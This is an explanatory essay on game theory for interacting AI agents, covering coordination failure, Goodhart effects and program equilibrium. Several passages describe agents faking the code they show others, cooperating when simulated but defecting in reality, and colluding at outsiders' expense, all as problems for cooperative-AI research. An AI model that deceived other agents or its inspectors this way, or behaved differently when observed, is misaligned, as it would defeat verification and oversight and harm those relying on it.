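# Will advanced AI agents cooperate or fail together? Equilibrium selection, coordination failure and Goodhart effects in multi-agent systems

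## Games, equilibria and proxies: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. It may buy supplies, write code or negotiate a contract for its principal, the person or organisation it represents. As companies and governments deploy more agents, the agents interact with one another, and their principals' interests usually overlap only in part. Two purchasing agents may both seek a deal but at different prices. The routing agents of two delivery firms may choose the same clear road and congest it by sending every van there.

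Researchers disagree about whether capable agents in such situations will reach outcomes that suit all of them or ones they would all have wanted to avoid. Some expect the agents to find the good outcomes, while others think they can still clash or settle for less than they could have had. Some researchers trace the danger to the imperfect measures that agents optimise, even when the agents share a goal, and others worry most about agents that cooperate well with each other at everybody else's expense. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) survey the risks and warn that aligning every agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems*, from the AI Safety Book, makes the more general point that agents can each act rationally in their own interest and together produce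 an outcome that none of them wants.

That sounds paradoxical. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how it happens.

### Kinds of game and kinds of outcome

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number representing how much the player likes the result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course, divides games by how far the players' interests agree. In a fully cooperative game, whatever is good for one player is equally good for the rest. Robots that move stock around a single warehouse come close to this. In a fully competitive or zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always another's loss. All other games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and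 partly conflict. People who fish the same lake to feed their families are in a mixed-motive game, as are nearly all people who deal with each other.

The central concept for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, which *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) describes as a combination of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent has an incentive to move away alone. Agents may randomise their choices, for example by tossing a coin. Because the definition considers only moves by a single agent, an equilibrium can persist even if all the agents would gain by moving together. The definition also does not explain how agents reach an equilibrium.

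Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can build a very strong chess or poker program without knowing whom it will face. This guarantee disappears in mixed-motive and fully cooperative games, which often have many incompatible solutions. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right both work, but only if all drivers follow the same rule.

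Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if no available change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The joint maximum is the available outcome with the highest total payoff to a stated group of agents. It is always Pareto-efficient for that group, since a change that helped one member and hurt none would raise the total. The joint maximum depends on who is in the group. Two sellers who fix a high price may reach the joint maximum for themselves, but the joint maximum is a different outcome if the group includes their customers.

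A joint minimum is an outcome that every agent likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. The outcome with the lowest total payoff is the extreme case, but less bad outcomes can also be joint minima. Each agent's own ranking of outcomes is enough to identify a joint minimum, whereas finding the joint maximum requires adding up different agents' payoffs, which presupposes a common scale. Two-player zero-sum games have no joint minimum, because any outcome that is worse for one player is better for the other.

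### The stag hunt

The standard example of a game with a good and a poor equilibrium comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer if each stays at his post, but when a hare runs past, any of them can leave his post to chase it. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowboat, who get nowhere unless both row. Here is a version with numbers, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

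| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A lone stag hunter catches nothing. A hare hunter always eats, and does slightly better when the partner hunts stag, because they then don't compete for hares.

If both players hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from a payoff of 4 to 3. Neither has a reason to switch alone, so (stag, stag) is a Nash equilibrium. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0, so (hare, hare) is also an equilibrium, although both players would prefer (stag, stag).

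What a player should do therefore depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then pays 4*p* on average, and hunting hare pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is above 2/3. A player who is 60 per cent confident in a willing partner should still go after the hare. (If each player hunts stag with probability exactly 2/3, neither can gain by changing, and this is a third equilibrium, with an average payoff of 8/3 each. The players then end up mismatched four times in nine.)

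The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which of the two stable patterns the players will adopt. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten set out to find rational criteria that would pick a single equilibrium as the solution of any game, and two of their concepts have become standard. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does, as (stag, stag) does in the table. Risk dominance compares how risky it is to aim for each equilibrium. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is better when the other agent is equally likely to choose either action. At *p* = 1/2, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare has 2.5, so (hare, hare) is risk-dominant. The same result follows from comparing what each player loses by deviating alone, which is 2 from (hare, hare)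 and 1 from (stag, stag). The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, and this product is 4 for (hare, hare) and 1 for (stag, stag).

The two criteria can favour the same equilibrium. If a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag got 1 instead of 3, stag would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 0.4, and (stag, stag) would be dominant in both senses. Small differences in the payoff for hunting stag alone, or for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, can thus determine how confident players must be in each other before they choose stag.

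Where the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) notes that they knew the justification was questionable. Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. The usual argument for the good equilibrium is that players who could talk would persuade each other to hunt stag, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson think this comes close to assuming that the group is rational, when a theory needs to explain what each member would do. They test the intuition with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting has a positive expected value only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.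 The stricter versions of Nash equilibrium in the literature don't settle the matter either, because a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium is strictly worse off, and any equilibrium with that property passes all the established tests.

Coordination is harder in larger groups. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not. In van Damme and Carlsson's general model, each of *n* hunters can hunt hare for a safe payoff *x* or try for a share of the stag worth 1. If the stag hunt needs everybody to join, hare is risk-dominant for two hunters once *x* exceeds 0.5. Their formula puts this threshold at about 0.38 for three hunters and about 0.18 for ten, and it keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. The threshold is higher when the hunt can succeed with a few hunters absent, so the result applies to projects that need unanimity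 rather than to large groups in general.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt becomes a different problem if the payoff for hunting hare while the other player hunts stag rises from 3 to 5.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting now gives a player a higher payoff whatever its partner does (5 rather than 4 if the partner cooperates, 2 rather than 0 if it defects), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but trust is not enough to achieve it, because even a player who is certain that its partner will cooperate does better by defecting. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. Hammond and colleagues give a small, near-term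 example in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. Each user gains a little from having such an assistant, but nobody can book a table if everyone has one.

Repetition connects the two games. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Each player either always defects or plays Trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and defecting from then on. Over the whole sequence, two Trigger players expect 7.5 each and two constant defectors expect 5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector expects 7 and the Trigger player expects 4.

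These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Trigger is the best reply to Trigger, and constant defection is the best reply to itself. Trigger does better than defection only if the partner plays it with probability above 2/3, coincidentally the same threshold as in the first table. Repetition has made cooperation possible, but a player who tries it still risks meeting a partner who defects. When more strategies are available, the number of equilibria grows enormously, a result made precise by the folk theorem. Repetition therefore helps much more with creating good equilibria than with selecting one of them.

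### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is a common measure of how much agents lose when they settle in a poor equilibrium. It is the best available total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the best total is 8 and the worst equilibrium, (hare, hare), has a total of 4. The price of anarchy is therefore 8/4 = 2, which means the players can be in equilibrium and still get only half the best total.

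Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou devised the price of anarchy for computer networks. Payoffs there are delays, so the ratio is inverted and becomes the worst equilibrium's delay divided by the lowest possible delay. When two agents with equal loads share two identical links, the delay is lowest if each agent uses a different link. But it is also an equilibrium for each agent to choose a link by coin toss. They then choose the same link half the time, so the busier link carries 1.5 loads on average instead of 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 3/2, and for two identical links it is never higher, however many agents there are. The bound rises slowly as links are added.

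A companion measure, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. As *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) explains, it measures what the agents would still lose if a well-meaning coordinator could pick the equilibrium for them. The stag hunt has a price of stability of 8/8 = 1, so a coordinator who could only choose among equilibria could still achieve the best possible total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the only equilibrium yields 4 out of a possible 8, so both measures equal 2 and the coordinator could not improve the outcome. For anyone who hopes to steer AI agents towards good outcomes, the price of stability is the more useful measure, since it separates losses due to the choice of equilibrium from losses that only a change in the game can remove.

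Both measures assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, warns that the bounds are meaningless if they don't, and looks for bounds that also cover agents who are still experimenting. In the stag hunt, for example, if one player hunts stag and the other hare, the total payoff is 3, which is lower than in the worst equilibrium.

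### Proxies and Goodhart effects

So far the payoffs have stood for what the players really want. In practice, an AI agent optimises something a developer can measure as a proxy for the goal, such as a test score or a sales figure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal when the proxy is optimised. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants.

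- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects luck. If skill and luck vary equally in an exam (and both follow the usual bell curve), a student who scores 30 points above average is, on expectation, only 15 points above average in skill. No choice of measure avoids this entirely unless the measure is exact.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than their makers designed them for, and a rule that links measured wind speed to storm damage then fails in the worst storms.
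- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link. A planner who puts windmills wherever the wind is strongest may build so many that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. The stock example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law already involves two parties. Interactions among many optimisers add further Goodhart effects, which are part of the view that imperfect measures make agents fail together. In any game, an agent trained on a proxy responds to the proxy payoffs, while its principal receives the real ones. Two such agents can therefore reach the joint maximum of the proxy payoffs and leave both principals at a joint minimum of the real payoffs.

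### Four routes to a joint minimum

Four kinds of failure can leave agents with an outcome they all dislike, and a remedy for one kind may be useless for the others.

Two agents may be stuck in a stable but poor equilibrium, like two hunters who both hunt hare in a stag hunt. Each understands the game, predicts the other correctly and makes the best reply, so neither is making an error that more intelligence would correct. They lack a way to switch together, or enough confidence that the other will switch.

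In miscoordination, by contrast, the agents' predictions fail and they choose actions that belong to different equilibria, as when one waits for the stag while the other chases the hare. Hammond and colleagues, who use the term only for agents with the same goal, tested a traffic case with two language models. They fine-tuned one on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models are old (versions of GPT-3.5) and the training made a clash almost certain, so the result does not measure what current agents can do. It does show that two agents can each be competent by the standards of their own training and still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect better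 communication to remove much of this trouble, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

A dilemma with no good equilibrium, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, is harder to solve. Talk alone does not help, because a promise to cooperate does not change the incentive to defect. The game itself has to change, through repetition, penalties or binding agreements.

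Lastly, the agents may be mistaken about the game they are in. Standard game theory assumes that all players see the same game. Hypergame theory drops this assumption. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) formally defines a hypergame as a set of players together with one perceived game for each. The classic example is the fall of France in 1940. As *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) retells the analysis, the French High Command saw a choice between reinforcing the Maginot line and reinforcing the north, but the main German attack came between the two, through the Ardennes. Misperception hurt only one side in that case, but it can hurt every player. Suppose that two agents are in the stag hunt above and each wrongly believes that a lone hare hunter gets 5, so that the game looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Both hunt hare and receive 2, as they expected, and they never reach the outcome they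 are wrong about. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) describes the general pattern, in which players who all act as the others expect have no reason to revise their picture of the game, even if it is false.

Misperceiving a game can also help players cooperate. *Hypergame Rationalisability* constructs cases in which two players are in a prisoner's dilemma, but each perceives a game whose payoffs include some weight on the other's payoff, so both prefer mutual cooperation. A more accurate view of the game therefore does not always lead to a better result for the group.

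Views on whether AI agents will cooperate differ over which of these routes remain open to capable agents. Better prediction and communication would plausibly make miscoordination rarer and correct many mistakes about the game. It is much less clear how much they would help agents in a poor equilibrium that they all already understand.

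## The view that capable agents will reach outcomes good for all of them

Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. The reasoning behind the hypothesis starts from a puzzle about war. War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. If both sides are intelligent enough to see this, why do they fight? Clifton calls this the inefficiency puzzle in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* and applies it to any outcome that all the agents like less than another available one.

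Two common explanations for conflict are that the sides cannot bind themselves to keep a settlement, and that each hides how strong or determined it is. People struggle to solve either problem because they cannot see each other's thoughts. Software agents may have less trouble, since other agents can read their code, copy it and run it in advance. On the optimistic view, capable agents would use these abilities to remove the obstacles to a good outcome. Clifton takes the argument seriously but thinks even extremely capable agents may sometimes fight.

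### Commitments that depend on other commitments

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine AI agents managing two charitable funds, each with a last $10,000 to spend. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and places no value on cleaning the other town's. The payoffs, in thousands of units, are as follows.

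| | Fund 2 spends on climate | Fund 2 cleans its streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 spends on climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 cleans its streets** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both funds clean their streets and get 30, although both would prefer 40.

A fund that binds itself unconditionally to spend on climate hurts itself, because the other fund can then get 50 by cleaning its streets. It does better to bind itself on the condition that the other fund has made the same commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), a research agenda, makes the general point that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not.

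Conditional commitments can be circular, however. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, a divorcing couple may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other lawyer is also flexible and is aggressive otherwise. Whatever one spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for the other as any alternative, and if both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

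The theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure no matter what the other did. Kalai and colleagues prove that a suitable set of commitments can make every such outcome an equilibrium, even though each player remains free not to commit. For the two funds, these outcomes include 40 each. The method also extends to more players.

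Some good outcomes require a shared lottery. Suppose that two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. Players who randomise separately cannot both average more than 3.125. In the commitments that Kalai and colleagues construct, each player also submits a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides who fights. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other picks its number at random, so each can average 5.

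An outcome that is good for the players may still be bad for others. For example, shops that promise to match any competitor's price are also making a conditional commitment, which can keep prices as high as a monopolist would set them. A later section covers this kind of collusion.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, makes these commitments concrete. Each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's text before choosing an action. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. They call a program that always defects DefectBot and one that always cooperates CooperateBot. If the two funds choose among these three programs, they face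 the following game.

| | CliqueBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 40, 40 | 30, 30 | 50, 20 |
| **DefectBot** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 50, 20 |
| **CooperateBot** | 20, 50 | 20, 50 | 40, 40 |

When both funds submit CliqueBot, both cooperate. If one fund switches to any other program, the other fund's CliqueBot defects, and the fund that switched gets at most 30. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the funds play only once.

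The ability to commit makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. If one fund submits DefectBot, the other can earn at most 30 whatever program it submits, so when both submit DefectBot, neither has a reason to change.

Defenders of the optimistic view have a good reply to this. In the table, CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot in every column, and better against another CliqueBot. The stag hunter in the earlier example needed to be more than two-thirds confident in its partner, but a fund that submits CliqueBot needs hardly any confidence, because CliqueBot defects against a defector and so does as well as DefectBot would.

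Trial and error might also lead agents to cooperate. Suppose a share *q* of a large population uses CliqueBot, the rest use DefectBot, and they meet at random. CliqueBots earn 30 + 10*q* on average and DefectBots earn 30, so CliqueBot spreads from any starting share if agents copy whatever is doing well. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies replicator dynamics, a standard model of this kind of imitation, and finds that it can select cooperative equilibria even when each program has only partial information about the other. In its experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. But Conitzer and Oesterheld point to experiments with program games in which standard learning algorithms ended up at mutual defection. The outcome evidently depends on how agents come to have their programs as well as on what the programs earn.

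CliqueBot's advantage also depends on the short list of programs in the table. Barasz and colleagues point out that programs can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, so no program does best against all others. For example, an opponent that cooperated only with DefectBot would make DefectBot the better choice. They doubt such perverse programs would arise naturally. Clifton likewise considers it implausible, though not impossible, that agents would defect for fear of meeting programs that punish cooperators.

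### Cooperation without identical code

A more practical weakness of CliqueBot is that an extra space in one program's code makes both programs defect. Agents from different developers would have very different code. Barasz and colleagues therefore study FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, each seems unable to cooperate until the other does. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent deadlock. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself.

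1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The formal system can itself carry out the reasoning in step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof, provided that it searches long enough, and cooperates.

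The outcome depends on what the programs do by default. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. By the same argument, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect would both defect, so programs that sound more generous than FairBot can get a worse result.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the mathematics it relies on is sound. It works across programming languages, and two FairBots can often cooperate even if they use different formal systems. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which in the funds' game means getting 40 when it could have had 50. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. PrudentBot requires a further proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot, so it exploits CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

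Searching for proofs can take impossibly long, and two programs that each start by running the other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends when one program cooperates outright, and every earlier program in the chain copies that choice. A DefectBot would average 30.2 against this program (50 one time in a hundred and 30 the rest of the time), compared with 40 for cooperating.

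Barasz and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet show that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, mainly because the results assume that the players exchange their code with perfect reliability.

### Conditional disclosure and joint successors

Code can reveal more than its owner wants. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) shows how secrets can lead to a war that both sides would rather avoid. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each. Country 1 proposes a split, which country 2 can accept or reject by going to war. Suppose, for illustration, that country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and that each side loses 0.1 in any war. Country 1 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the army is strong.

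Country 2 would accept an offer of 0.6 whether it is weak or strong, leaving country 1 with 0.4. Only a weak country 2 would accept 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 if country 2 is weak and expects 0.2 from war if country 2 is strong. Country 1's expected payoff is then 0.44, so it makes the low offer. If country 2 is in fact strong, they fight, and their expected payoffs are 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8 because war destroys a fifth of the territory's value.

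A strong country 2 could prevent this by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could gain by attacking. After the inspection, country 1 would offer at most 0.6, which is no more than country 2 expects from war, and would also attack the weak point. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. Under conditional disclosure, country 2 admits them only if country 1 has already committed not to attack the weak point and to offer 0.7 if the army proves strong. Country 1 then gets 0.3 and country 2 gets 0.7 without a war, and both are better off.

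If country 2 could reveal only its strength, it would not need the condition. Strong countries would open their barracks, so country 1 would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton think AI agents may often be unable to separate the two kinds of information, because sharing an agent's source code or all the parameters of its neural network may expose exploitable weaknesses along with its intentions. They prove that agents capable of conditional commitment and conditional disclosure always have an efficient equilibrium available, even when each has private information.

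Clifton adds two methods that only software could use. Agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the information that a bargain requires. Or they could perform a "value handshake" by building a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty. Neither party then has to trust the other to keep its promises, although both must be sure that the successor has the agreed goal and that the other has handed over control.

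These plans could fail because AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other or design a successor. An agent that takes the time to redesign itself to be transparent may also fall behind a rival that does not. Some agents may be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that need a lot of computation.

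### How does an agent know it was shown the real code?

All these schemes require an agent to know that the program it inspected is the program it will face. The other agent could hand over a doctored copy or keep a second version running elsewhere. It could also show its true code and change it afterwards, a problem *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises for program equilibrium. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) questions whether it is practical for agents to reveal their code at all.

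If fakes are undetectable, the funds are back in the original dilemma. A fund that displays CliqueBot and secretly runs DefectBot gets 50, and the fund that trusted it gets 20. Imperfect inspection can still prevent this. Let *d* be the probability that the other fund detects a fake and defects in response. A faker then expects 50 − 20*d*, while an honest fund gets 40, so an honest fund does better if inspection catches more than half of all fakes. Inspection has to be more reliable if the gain from faking is larger or the loss from detection is smaller.

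Simulation can also fail if a program can tell when another agent is simulating it, because the program could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this by withholding any information about how deep in a chain of simulations a program is running. Uncertainty about whether a situation is simulated can even encourage cooperation. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, one agent can give $10 to another. The money triples on the way, and the recipient may send some of it back. A recipient that is sure the situation is real has no selfish reason to return anything. But if the recipient thinks the giver may be simulating it to decide whether to give, it has a reason to return a good share. It is unclear how long a highly capable agent would remain uncertain, since it might find clues that the simulation's designers overlooked.

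One remedy is to let the other side read the code on the machine where the agent actually runs. Another is for a trusted third party to host both agents and certify what they are. This is probably the most realistic arrangement for commercial agents, but it requires them to trust the host instead of each other, and *Conditional Recall* warns that mediators may have their own interests. Defenders of the optimistic view can also argue that agents much more capable than people may find ways to verify each other that nobody can now foresee. But such agents may also find new ways to deceive each other, and there is little basis for predicting which ability would improve faster.

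### Reasoning from similarity

Agents that already know they think alike might not need to inspect any code. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for the idea that rational players can cooperate on this basis. Barasz and colleagues quote a version of the argument that compares the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. If the agents managing the two funds always choose alike, they get either 40 each or 30 each, so each agent should make the choice it wants both to make.

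The match does not need to be exact. Let *r* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. An agent that cooperates expects 40*r* + 20(1 − *r*), and one that defects expects 30*r* + 50(1 − *r*). Cooperating has the higher expected value when *r* is above 3/4.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. It is valid under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do. Under causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter, and one agent's cooperation does not cause the other's, so a causal reasoner defects even against its own copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that people almost never face copies of themselves but that software agents may do so often, since many users can run the same agent. They also cite evidence that a common kind of learning algorithm behaves more like a causal reasoner than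 an evidential one. Developers therefore cannot assume that agents will cooperate just because they are copies.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a way for agents to cooperate without settling the philosophical dispute. Each player submits a policy that receives a single number measuring how much the two policies differ. Suppose both policies cooperate when the number is small. If one player switches to a policy that defects more, the number rises and the other policy also defects more. The switch therefore causes the player's loss, so even a causal reasoner has a reason to avoid it. Machine-learning methods also found cooperative equilibria of this kind in games with more complicated actions.

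A single number is much easier to share than source code, but the scheme depends heavily on what the number measures. The paper proves that for any individually rational pair of strategies, some measure of difference makes the pair an equilibrium. It does not establish whether agents would have a suitable measure in practice. An agent could exploit its partner if it resembled the partner in every respect the measure covered and differed only in the decision at hand.

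Similarity alone also doesn't help when the agents need to do different things. In the contest over a prize, two exact copies would both fight or both give up unless something outside them, such as a coin toss, distinguished one from the other.

### Which good outcome?

The theorems about commitments and programs show that many outcomes can be equilibria, and equal cooperation is only one of them. Suppose fund 1 spends all its money on climate, while fund 2 spends $6,000 on climate and $4,000 on its own streets. Each fund's program spends everything on streets if the other fund departs from this plan. Fund 1 gets 32 and fund 2 gets 44. The plan is an equilibrium because fund 1 would get only 30 if it departed. It is also Pareto-efficient. Fund 2 prefers it to 40 each, though fund 1 would prefer the same plan with the roles reversed.

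Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among so many equilibria takes a lot of coordination, but respond that the players can talk. They imagine an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Two people who could not communicate would almost certainly fail. If they could talk first, even without making binding commitments, they would probably sign the same contract, as buyers and sellers do every day. Clifton also thinks agents are unlikely to settle on an inefficient equilibrium when an efficient one is available.

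This reply is convincing for mutual defection, which both funds want to escape. It is less convincing for dividing the gains, because talk reveals the disagreement without resolving it. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that FairBot and PrudentBot would turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without showing how to solve them. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself than for the others, and that the resulting combination of strategies may be neither stable nor good.

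Binding commitments can make such a mismatch worse. If each fund has irrevocably submitted a program that demands 44 for itself and cleans streets unless the other fund accepts, both get 30. Clifton concludes that incompatible commitments remain a danger no matter how credible the agents' promises are, though fallback arrangements such as safe Pareto improvements might limit the damage.

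## The view that capable agents can still clash or settle badly

Binding promises give agents more good outcomes to choose from, but they do not ensure that agents choose the same one. Much of the argument for expecting trouble comes from Jesse Clifton and others at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. They claim that capability, even combined with loyalty to one's principal, does not rule out outcomes that everyone involved dislikes, though they do not predict that capable agents will usually fight.

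### Deploying an agent as a move in a game

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the principals as the players. Each principal makes a single move, simultaneously with the others, by deploying a learning agent that acts on its behalf from then on. The agent bases its actions on everything it has observed, so the principal is in effect choosing a complete plan for responding to the other agents. Clifton assumes that each agent's goal perfectly captures what its principal values, so misalignment cannot cause any bad outcome in the model.

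Ideally, the outcome would score well on a welfare function, a rule for rating outcomes for the whole group, such as the sum of the payoffs. The agents would also be in equilibrium, meaning that no principal could gain by deploying a different one. This arrangement would enforce itself, but only if each agent expected the others to play their parts in the same equilibrium. Agreeing on a welfare function does not guarantee that expectation, because several combinations of agents may score equally well. Riché and Clifton, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, warn that principals who select their equilibria independently may do badly.

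### The folk theorem and asymmetric Chicken

According to the folk theorem, as stated in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), nearly any individually rational payoff can occur in some Nash equilibrium if a game goes on for long enough. Agents can therefore have many equilibria to choose from. One way to construct such an equilibrium is to choose a sequence of moves that gives each player more on average than it could secure alone. Each player follows the sequence as long as the others do. If one departs from it, the others punish that player for long enough to cancel out any gain from departing.

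The harshest version of this strategy, grim trigger, punishes forever. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) notes that grim trigger is an equilibrium if every player uses it and can detect departures with certainty. He still considers it extremely dangerous because a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for good.

His example of the selection problem is an asymmetric version of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. A driver does best by driving on while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. If only player 1 swerves, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. If only player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. Whatever the other does, player 1 can guarantee itself at least −1.5 by always swerving, and player 2 can guarantee itself at least −1 the same way. By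 the folk theorem, any achievable pair of long-run average payoffs above those amounts can be an equilibrium.

| Pattern of play | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 ever swerves | −1.5 | 2 |
| Only player 2 ever swerves | 5 | −1 |
| They take turns to swerve | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 swerves in 12 rounds out of 19, player 2 in the other 7 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |

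Taking turns looks fair because both players give way equally often, but player 1 gets more than three times as much as player 2. The last pattern equalises the payoffs. Over 19 rounds, player 1 gets 7 × 5 − 12 × 1.5 = 17, and player 2 gets 12 × 2 − 7 × 1 = 17. Player 2 might ask for more, arguing that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

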